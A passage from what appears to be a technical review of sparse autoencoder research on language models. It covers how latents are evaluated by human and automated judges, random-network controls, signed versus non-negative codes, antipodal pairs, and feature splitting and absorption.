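People can also replace the language model in the third step. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) used five medical experts for this in *Explanations that Transfer*. Their SAE had 3,072 non-negative latents, with up to 64 active at a time, and it encoded embeddings of whole medical passages and search queries instead of single tokens. It was trained both to reconstruct the embeddings and to match queries to relevant passages.

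Each expert read descriptions of 30 latents, each paired with a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the latent was to be active in that passage. Fifteen of the passages activated their latent. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the experts rejected a passage that activated its latent.

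This is a good result for those latents, but Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores. It therefore shows that people agree with the automated method on its highest-scoring latents, but it is little evidence about the other 3,000 or so. Even for the selected group, 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent. Averaging the five experts' results also hides how well each one did.

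For a broader sample of latents, the automated predictions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the correct answers. On five collections of text that the SAE had not seen in training, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. A small language model made the predictions, so people might have done better.

The same automated test, unlike the human test, compared the SAE's latents with dense dimensions. On every collection, the latents scored higher than the dimensions of the original dense embeddings and those of a dense model trained for the same search task. The written explanations also helped the judge, since the correlation on the original collection fell from 0.44 to 0.31 when it read the example snippets instead. A weak judge may therefore need explanations, although Paulo and Belrose had good reasons to avoid them.

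### Does the strength of an activation mean anything?

The inputs that activate a latent most strongly are usually the easiest to interpret. In the intruder test, accuracy was up to 20 points higher for inputs in the top decile of activation than for those in the bottom decile. Accuracy in the bottom decile was still above chance, and it exceeded 75 percent for the best latents.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. They built puzzles from five snippets that all activated the latent, four from one decile of activation strength and one, the intruder, from another. If the latent stands for a yes-or-no property, the intruder should be impossible to find. If it measures an amount, such as how angry a text is, snippets from distant deciles should be easy to tell apart, and it shouldn't matter which decile supplies the intruder.

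The results fit neither picture. Llama 3.1 70B found a snippet from the bottom decile among four from the top in 51 percent of the puzzles. It found a strong snippet among four weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Perhaps strong snippets share a clear theme while weak ones vary, so that a strong one does not stand out among them. But that would better explain a score at chance than one below it.

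In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent that fired inside the documentation of Python programs in its top seven activation deciles, but in all sorts of text in the lower ones. They worried that the exact strength of each activation can carry information people can't read, so they used a binary code. It works like TopK, except that every surviving activation is set to 1.

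Quirke and colleagues compared binary and ordinary codes mainly on transcoders trained on SmolLM2. The binary latents had equal or better average fuzzing scores at every layer and sparsity level. However, replacing part of the language model with a binary transcoder harmed its predictions more than using an ordinary one, so the activation strengths carried information that the model used.

The advantage in readability also disappeared when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fires. Suppose that 99 latents each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57, because most activations come from the low-scoring latent. The binary transcoders had latents like this, and the most active one fired on more than half of all tokens for no visible reason. No latent in the ordinary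 transcoder fired on more than a tenth.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak activations had moved into these frequently active latents. If so, some of what makes a network's activations hard to interpret can be moved around but not removed. The training method could also be the cause, since binary codes are harder to train. Either way, ignoring weak activations makes a code look more interpretable than it is.

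They also checked whether readable latents matter more to the model. They sorted latents by fuzzing score into groups with about the same total number of activations, then removed one group at a time. Removing either of the two highest-scoring groups had a larger effect than removing any of the others. Among the other groups, the effect hardly varied with the score.

### Inputs that a latent misses

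Most of these tests start from snippets that activate the latent. They can show that a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires on harmful requests, but not that it fires on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how consistently a latent fires on relevant text, which they call *sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 activating snippets, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent.

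They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

A language model might have written bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues ran a blinded check with human raters, who compared single snippets with a latent's real examples. The raters called 79 percent of the imitations that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the snippets that had activated it. People therefore could not see why the latent responded to some snippets and not others.

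The 82 latents are 6 percent of the readable ones, but the true share of insensitive latents could be much higher or lower. The researchers had to leave out latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, along with those that stopped firing on shortened text. These two filters removed 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. In the Gemma Scope collection, sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven other kinds of SAE. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active at once, so a sparser code can have latents that are easy to interpret but respond less reliably. Tian and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off that Balogh and colleagues had seen in word embeddings, where sparser dimensions had cleaner top words but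 covered less of each concept.

### Random networks

Coherent latents are evidence that a network has learned concepts only if a network that has learned nothing doesn't produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations of the trained models and of versions with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training, and others had random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones.

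In many settings, the fuzzing scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token occurred. Scores for this control were near chance.

The noise control suggests that the coherence comes from individual words. Even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, and any one word is rare. An SAE that splits these vectors into rare, non-negative components can therefore recover individual words, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to explain. One latent from an untrained Pythia model fired on "trainers" regardless of its meaning, with top examples that included tennis coaches, medical training equipment and a brand of running shoes.

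Heap and colleagues found signs of a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many distinct tokens activate a latent. Latents in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained networks tended to fire on more tokens in later layers. In random networks, the more tokens a latent fired on, the harder it was to explain. Only trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had a good explanation.

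Other experiments did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues got clearly better explanation scores from a trained one-layer model than from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In the board-game study that measured shrinkage, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that games differ from text because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input.

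### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead used three versions of the SAE, each partly random.

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
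- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine each latent's response keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

To test each latent, a language model read an explanation of it and classified 100 snippets, half of which activated the latent. The automated interpretability score was the share of snippets it classified correctly. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.90, and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7.

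The table gives three other measures for the same SAEs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a label, such as a person's profession, from one latent. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other facts.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
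|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong for some of the comparisons. Across several layers, models and SAE types, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. They ran the interpretability test only once, so its result has not been checked across layers, models and SAE types.

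The 0.88 is also less surprising because an interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. The soft-frozen directions could also move somewhat. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for coherence, and its scores fell a long way. Nearly a third of its latents were still fairly readable, so a trained model's activations must be organised well enough for random directions to sometimes pick out a theme.

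An SAE's latents may be meaningful only in groups, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that this would not justify the usual practice of labeling and editing them one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the best five latents instead of the best one. The best random version scored 3 to 8 percent lower than the trained SAE, a gap they consider small.

Neither team takes its results as proof that SAEs fail. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from trained networks than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise take the similar average scores for trained and random networks to show that a metric can fail to distinguish what a network learned from what was there without training.

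A high coherence score alone is therefore weak evidence of learned structure. The "trainers" latent would probably do very well in the intruder test, because its four activating snippets would all have the same word highlighted. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as well supported only if it also holds up against difficult negative examples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. For a latent described as "running shoes", this would mean showing people sentences about tennis trainers and about sneakers, and checking that the latent activates only on those about sneakers.

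## Opposite concepts: what is gained and lost by allowing negative values

Almost all the SAEs described so far have non-negative codes. Zhu and colleagues derived the standard activation functions and a signed alternative from the same sparse coding step. They argue from three premises that the non-negativity constraint does harm.

1. Some concepts lie on one axis with two poles. A network moves its activation one way along a direction for "man" and the opposite way for "woman".
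2. A non-negative latent can add its direction but never subtract it. A non-negative code therefore needs two latents with opposite directions, called an *antipodal pair*, or it loses one of the poles.
3. Two latents are worse than one. They fragment the concept, use up space in the dictionary, and force anyone who wants to steer the model along the axis to find both halves.

The first premise is about the network's geometry, so we can't settle it from the meanings of words. "Man" and "woman" are probably the best case for it. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests a consistent gender direction. But men and women are also both people. Suppose the network represents "man" as p + g and "woman" as p − g, where p is what they share and g is gender. If p and g are equally long and at right angles, then "man" and "woman"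 are also at right angles, and only their gender components point in opposite directions.

Sparsity discourages a single gender latent, even in a signed code. If p and g have length 1, describing "man" with one latent for people and one for gender takes two active latents and an L1 of 2. A single latent that points at "man" has an L1 of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours separate "man" and "woman" latents, for the same reason that it led to separate directions for Hoyer's double bars, so sparsity can fragment a concept even without non-negativity.

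"Hot" and "cold" raise the same problem, because writers use both words about weather, food and water. Their other meanings aren't opposites either, since "cold" can refer to an illness and "hot" can mean spicy. A signed temperature latent would also be zero for both a sentence about lukewarm water and a sentence about tax law, although only the first describes a temperature.

"French" and "not French" do not fit the first premise, because English, Hindi and Python code have little in common except that they are not French. One latent that is positive for French text and zero for everything else is enough, as the argument that people store only positive facts would suggest. In a signed code, negative values of that latent could represent something unrelated.

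### When one axis needs two latents

The second premise is not strictly true, because an offset can let one non-negative latent cover both poles, as in the linear codes of Whittington and colleagues. However, the latent is then active on nearly every input.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out when a pair of opposite latents has a lower L1 norm than a single latent. Each input is a single number x, and the code is non-negative with an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, reconstruction is almost perfect and the best code is the one with the lowest L1 norm. If one latent represents values above an offset b and the other represents values below it, the L1 norm for an input is |x − b|. The average of this distance is lowest when b is the median of the data.

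If the median lies inside the range, some inputs fall on each side of it and the code needs two latents. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median. Nothing lies below it, so one latent is enough. A variable therefore gets one latent if it is above its minimum less than half the time, and an antipodal pair otherwise. (If more than half of the inputs share the highest value, one latent pointing the other way is enough.)

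Dorrell also considered a cluster of unusually high values. Giving it a third latent would not reduce the total L1, because two latents pointing the same way have the same total L1 as one. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two became active.

Here is the rule applied to the three examples, with invented frequencies. The last three columns give the average L1 for each code with its best offset.

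| Axis | Distribution of values | One non-negative latent | Antipodal pair | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man/woman | −1 on 4% of tokens, 0 on 90%, 1 on 6% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hot/cold, in weather reports | Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| French/not French | 0 on 95% of tokens, 1 on 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Representing gender takes a pair of latents because the 90 percent of tokens that have no gender are in the middle of the range, not at its minimum. Each latent in the pair is then rarely active. A yes-or-no property, such as whether the text is French, takes only one latent because one of its two values must cover at least half of the text. If the corpus were mostly French, the offset would move to the French end and the latent would fire on everything that was not French.

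The pair and the signed latent have the same L1 in every row. They also have the same L0, since only one half of a pair is active at a time. Splitting an axis therefore adds an entry to the dictionary without increasing activity, so the third premise is mainly a claim about dictionary size and convenience.

### Dense latents in real models

Antipodal pairs occur in SAEs trained on language models, but the clearest ones are largely unrelated to opposites like man and woman. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies *dense latents*, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were training errors.

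To find opposite pairs, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent by multiplying the cosine between their encoder directions by the cosine between their dictionary directions. The highest product was the latent's score. If two latents have opposite encoder directions and opposite dictionary directions, the product is (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also give 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents that were active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

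They then tested whether the dense latents came from the training method or from the network. They removed the directions of all the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the network's activations seem to contain something dense.

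Some of these latents tracked how far a token was from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. One pair tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. In an early layer, one latent fired on words with a lot of content, while its partner fired on names and function words such as "the" and "in". These are mostly properties that every token has to some degree, and Dorrell's rule predicts pairs for such properties. The rule also explains the upper limit of 50 percent, because no more than half of the data can lie on either side of the median.

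Dorrell also reports that, in the same study, the pairs disappear when the activation function allows negative values. This is good evidence that non-negativity causes the split, at least for dense properties.

An antipodal pair need not stand for one true property. The pair lets a non-negative code subtract a direction, so the code regains the cancellation that the constraint was supposed to prevent. In the earlier two-factor example, splitting each variable at zero made the L1 penalty prefer the mixed axes again. Sun and colleagues, who could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, similarly warn that these latents may cover the right set of directions without lining up with the individual properties.

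The meaning of some pairs in the middle layers changed from text to text. In one text, the first latent of a pair fired on facts about casinos and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent and had a language model judge which latent's passages the generated text resembled. For the most successful pairs, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest such a pair may track which topic is currently active, whatever the topics are.

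### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues propose a small change to TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of the code. Their version, *AbsTopK*, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. To illustrate the benefit, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in using "man" or "woman", and found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs were trained on two middle layers of each of four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each code was 16 times as wide as the activations. AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions usually worsened the model's predictions the least.

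AbsTopK has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with meaning. Its latents can be positive or negative, so at equal width it has twice as many one-way directions to choose from as TopK. A TopK SAE with twice as many latents would have been a useful control.

The researchers also ran six tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. The table shows the scores averaged over the eight combinations of model and layer. Higher is better in every row.

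| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Settings where AbsTopK was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
| Disabling one classifier but not the others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not the others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
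| Avoiding feature absorption | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8, with one tie |

AbsTopK was clearly ahead only in the first two tests. In the other four, the average differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues give no error estimates for them. When predicting labels, AbsTopK came last at one layer of Pythia and one of Qwen, so the paper's claim that it wins across all the tasks is too strong.

The first test starts with a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses on examples in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The researchers switch off some latents linked to gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced examples. A signed code may have a built-in advantage, since switching off one signed gender latent removes both poles, while the same edit might take two latents in a non-negative code. This is convenient, but it doesn't show that the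 signed latent is easier to understand. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, also point out that a 2026 audit questioned the reliability of the methods behind the first two tests.

Zhu and colleagues compared the SAEs for steering with *difference-in-means*, a simple method that needs labelled examples. It averages the activations for texts with a concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. The researchers tried to raise scores on HarmBench, a safety test, while preserving scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

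| Method, applied to Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU | 69.5 | 48.8 |
| TopK | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| AbsTopK | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| Difference-in-means | 70.8 | 51.0 |

AbsTopK beat both non-negative SAEs on safety and MMLU in all four settings tested, two in Gemma and two in Qwen. Its safety score was at most about 2 points higher than that of the better non-negative SAE. The clearest benefit was in Gemma, where steering with AbsTopK lowered the MMLU score by about 1 point, compared with 3 to 4 points for the non-negative SAEs. AbsTopK and difference-in-means performed nearly equally. However, the experiment steered the models only towards safer answers, so it did not test whether one latent can steer in both directions.

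Zhu and colleagues claim in their abstract that AbsTopK "enhances interpretability", but they did not test the meaning of its latents with human judges. They also skipped automated interpretability scoring, citing doubts about its reliability based on Heap and colleagues' experiments on random networks. They chose the man/woman latent as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such latents are.

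### Signed latents at half the width

Wieciech and colleagues wanted a signed SAE in which the number of active latents could vary from token to token. They started from the gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Their *sign-aware gated SAE* (SA-GSAE) gives each latent an upper and a lower threshold.

In the simplest case, the latent subtracts the offset from the activation and takes the dot product t of the result with its own dictionary direction. If the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, a t of 0.8 gives a value of 0.8, a t of 0.3 gives 0, and a t of −0.8 gives −0.8. The thresholds therefore don't shrink values that lie beyond them on either side.

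If a share p of all features come in exact opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only (1 − p/2) times as many latents as a non-negative one. The extra thresholds and gain add three numbers per latent to the roughly 2,048 for its direction. The signed dictionary therefore has fewer parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3 percent, but the true value of p is unknown.

On artificial data with axes that had two opposite poles, 128 signed latents reconstructed the data as well as 256 non-negative ones. In a harder test, 16 opposite pairs shared two dimensions. The signed SAE did well when one pair was active at a time. When two or more were active together, it captured fewer than 5 percent of the pairs in a single latent each, although the latents still carried some information about the signs. So even if a network contains opposite pairs, a signed SAE may not represent each pair with a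 single latent when superposition is severe.

Wieciech and colleagues took real activations from the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In each model, they used the output of the MLP block, the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), and the residual stream. This gave six settings, and they trained three SAEs from different random seeds in each. They compared an SA-GSAE with 16,384 latents to non-negative gated SAEs with either 16,384 or 32,768 latents, all at an L0 of 64.

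The table shows the SA-GSAE's result minus the non-negative SAE's. For dead latents, a change of −0.74 means the dead share of the dictionary was 74 percentage points lower in the SA-GSAE.

| Setting | Explained variance, against double width | Dead share, against double width | Explained variance, against equal width | Dead share, against equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −0.74 | +0.017 | −0.48 |
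| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.35 | −0.008 | −0.26 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.001 | −0.54 | 0.000 | −0.02 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −0.82 | +0.013 | −0.52 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.62 | −0.006 | −0.57 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.41 | −0.002 | +0.10 |

With half as many latents, the signed SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the wide non-negative one, and did better on the two MLP outputs. Its share of dead latents was lower by 0.35 to 0.82 in all six settings. At equal width, the signed SAE had no advantage in one residual stream and was at a disadvantage in the other.

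The signed SAE matched a non-negative SAE twice as wide, which is weaker evidence for opposite concepts than it sounds. In the Pythia MLP setting, about 74 percent of the wide non-negative SAE's latents were dead, leaving roughly 8,600 in use, while the signed SAE used almost all of its 16,384. Since the signed SAE had more working latents, we can't conclude that it matched the wider one by merging pairs. A simpler explanation may be that signed latents are less likely to die because they can activate in either direction.

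Allowing negative values does not guarantee better reconstruction either. In the same MLP setting, with 32,768 latents each, AbsTopK explained 67 percent of the variance despite having no dead latents, while the non-negative gated SAE explained 71 percent and the SA-GSAE 74 percent. The methods also differed in their encoders, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signs. Training was also less reliable for the SA-GSAE. At full width, its reconstructions collapsed in the SmolLM3 residual stream, though resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this in later runs.

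### Do the two sides mean opposite things?

Wieciech and colleagues checked this with a blinded audit. They sampled 150 SA-GSAE latents that were active on both sides, 25 from each setting. For each side, they collected 12 passages, marked the token on which the latent was active, and removed the latent's value and sign. Two language models then described each side and classified the two sides as opposite, on the same subject but not opposed, unrelated, or unclear.

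The researchers mixed in several controls. Some combined sides from two different SA-GSAE latents at random. Others came from AbsTopK latents or the most nearly opposite pairs of latents in non-negative gated SAEs.

| Source of the two sides | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| SA-GSAE latents | 64% |
| Random combinations | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Near-antipodal pairs from a non-negative SAE | 63% |

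Only 2 (1.5 percent) of the 135 SA-GSAE latents on which the judges agreed had opposite sides. None of the random combinations did, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. One of the two latents separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural ones. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36 percent of the latents.

The two judges were language models, and their agreement was moderate. They showed some ability at the task. Both recognised all four clear opposites that the researchers had included as a check, and when two sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, the judges rated them as related in 75 percent of cases. They probably missed some connections, but that would not explain why the signed latents looked so much like random combinations.

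These results weaken the first premise of the argument against non-negativity. If many nameable concepts had two poles on one axis, a signed SAE should have found more than a handful of them. Likewise, if non-negativity often split a single concept in two, judges who saw near-antipodal pairs side by side should have recognized the concept, but they usually found the halves unrelated. The audit leaves room for exceptions. It sampled latents rather than starting from a list of known opposites, and even 1.5 percent of the thousands of two-sided latents in a dictionary would be dozens of real axes.

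A calculation in the same paper helps explain why the two sides of a latent can represent unrelated concepts. Suppose one latent has to represent two equally common concepts that never occur together, and the cosine between their directions is c, which is zero or negative. The best single direction loses, on average, a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, a quarter when c is −0.5, and half when the directions are at right angles. Training therefore favors combining opposite directions, but the objective doesn't depend on whether their meanings are opposite. If the dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts, it may be worth putting an unrelated concept on the unused side of a latent despite the loss.

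### Pushing a latent both ways

The positive and negative sides of a latent can be unrelated and still have opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues took 146 of the sampled latents and set each one to values ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They recorded how each edit changed the log-probability of every possible next token. Their score is the correlation between the changes at the two extremes, with its sign reversed. A score of 1 means that every token the positive edit made more likely became proportionally less likely under the negative edit.

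| What the researchers changed | Score |
|---|---|
| One SA-GSAE latent | 0.83 on average, from 0.52 to 0.97 by setting |
| One AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| A random direction, both ways | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| A near-antipodal pair of non-negative latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The directions of the signed latents seem to have a strong and consistent effect on the output. Edits of the same size along a random direction changed the predictions in similar ways whichever way they pushed. This control shows that the result isn't explained by the model's response being close to linear for small enough edits, which would give opposite pushes opposite effects along almost any direction.

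The negative scores for the non-negative pairs are harder to interpret. If two dictionary directions were exact opposites, activating the second latent would change the activation in the same way as making the first one negative, so the pair should behave much like a signed latent. The low scores suggest that the matched pairs were not very close to opposite. If so, the experiment shows that good antipodal pairs are rare among the latents it examined, but it is weaker evidence about how non-negativity affects a true two-poled axis.

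Sun and colleagues found that closer pairs can work as an axis. Their steering method removed everything along the pair's directions, then added one direction or the other. When steering changed which latent's topic the text resembled, the change was in the intended direction in 81.5 percent of cases for one middle-layer pair of dense latents and 76.5 percent for another. Signed and non-negative SAEs can therefore both provide two-way control, but a signed SAE does so with a single latent, so the researcher doesn't have to search for a partner.

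Allowing negative values is less helpful when a latent's two sides are unrelated. Wieciech and colleagues describe a Pythia latent whose positive side fires on text about groups lobbying for education reform, and whose negative side fires on media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch and on sales pitches for products. They picked this example themselves, and an AI assistant wrote the descriptions. If the descriptions are right, pushing the latent below zero to suppress the lobbying groups would also push the model towards Murdoch's companies and sales pitches. Setting the latent to zero would avoid this, but then it offers no more control than a non-negative one.

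### Choosing a code

The evidence for signed codes is strongest for reconstructing activations with a small dictionary. They also seem useful for steering, although AbsTopK's advantage there was modest and the experiments covered few models. For interpreting a model's concepts, the case for non-negative codes is still stronger, because each latent has only one set of active inputs to explain, though that set can also be incoherent. A signed latent has two sets, one for each sign, and in the only blinded test so far, the two were usually unrelated.

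Any signed latent can be rewritten as two non-negative latents with opposite dictionary directions, one equal to its positive part and the other to the size of its negative part. The reconstruction, L0 and L1 all stay the same. Researchers who train a signed SAE can therefore label each side separately and describe the latent as an axis only if the labels are opposites. This avoids a misleading single label, but if training fitted one direction to two unrelated concepts, that direction is still a compromise between them.

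A better test would start from concepts instead of latents. Researchers could choose pairs such as man/woman, hot/cold and early/late in advance, along with one-sided properties such as French, and then train a signed and a non-negative SAE. The non-negative SAE would need twice as many latents, but apart from that the two should be identical. Human judges would have to rate each side without knowing which SAE it came from. This would show how often real opposites share an axis, and whether allowing negative values helps find them.

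## Nested and continuous concepts: how the constraints reshape what is found

Many concepts are nested, in the way that every Labrador is a dog and every comma is a punctuation mark. Sparse codes tend to break up groups of nested concepts in one of two ways.

In *feature splitting*, a broad latent splits into narrower ones as the dictionary gets wider. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one latent for it, while a larger SAE had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The narrow latents are readable, but none of them represents base64 in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts.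 The rest represent concepts the smaller SAE already covered, but more sparsely.

In *feature absorption*, the broad latent remains but does not fire on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how Gemma-2-2B spells. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 also fired on "SHORT" and other variants.

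The model still represented "short" as starting with S. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations along one direction. Latent 1085 was only weakly aligned with the S probe, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing latent 1085 sharply lowered the model's preference for the right letter. When the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

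They then measured how common this is. A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter fire, and one other latent, slightly aligned with the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the spelling. The *absorption rate* is the fraction of correctly classified words that are absorbed. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with wider dictionaries and sparser codes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend across the 26 letters for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires only weakly.

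### Why a silent latent costs less

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular unit vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A labrador is also a dog, so its activation is the sum, (1, 1). If the SAE has one latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1, giving an L1 of 2 and an L0 of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation at strength 1.41. If the "dog" latent doesn't fire on labradors, this reduces the L1 to 1.41 and the L0 to 1 with no loss of accuracy. The same arithmetic favored separate latents for "man" and "woman".

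If 25 of 100 tokens are about dogs, including 5 about labradors, the total L1 is 30 when "dog" fires on all 25 dog tokens. It falls to 27.1 when "dog" fires only on the 20 that aren't about labradors and the combined latent covers the other 5.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with the same frequencies, using artificial data built from four perpendicular features, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, the latent for the common feature did not activate whenever that rare feature was present.

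An ordinary encoder can easily produce this gap. If the encoder weights for the "dog" latent are (1, −1), its value is 0 for labradors and 1 for other dogs. The latent's dictionary direction can still be exactly (1, 0), so someone who inspects only the direction will find nothing wrong.

The penalty also rewards partial absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, let the narrow latent take over a share α of the broad feature. For the labrador, the L1 is then

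(1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

which falls steadily, from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. With TopK, only complete absorption saves a latent, but the SAE can then use the free place to reduce its error elsewhere.

None of this arithmetic depends on non-negativity, so a signed code should have the same problem. Jin and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B suggest that it does, though perhaps less severely. The absorption rate was 0.27 for TopK and 0.14 for its signed version, AbsTopK. But the AbsTopK latents were much harder to explain, with an automated interpretability score of 0.68 compared with 0.88 for TopK. This is one comparison at one layer and one sparsity level, but it adds to the case for non-negative codes when the aim is to interpret the latents.

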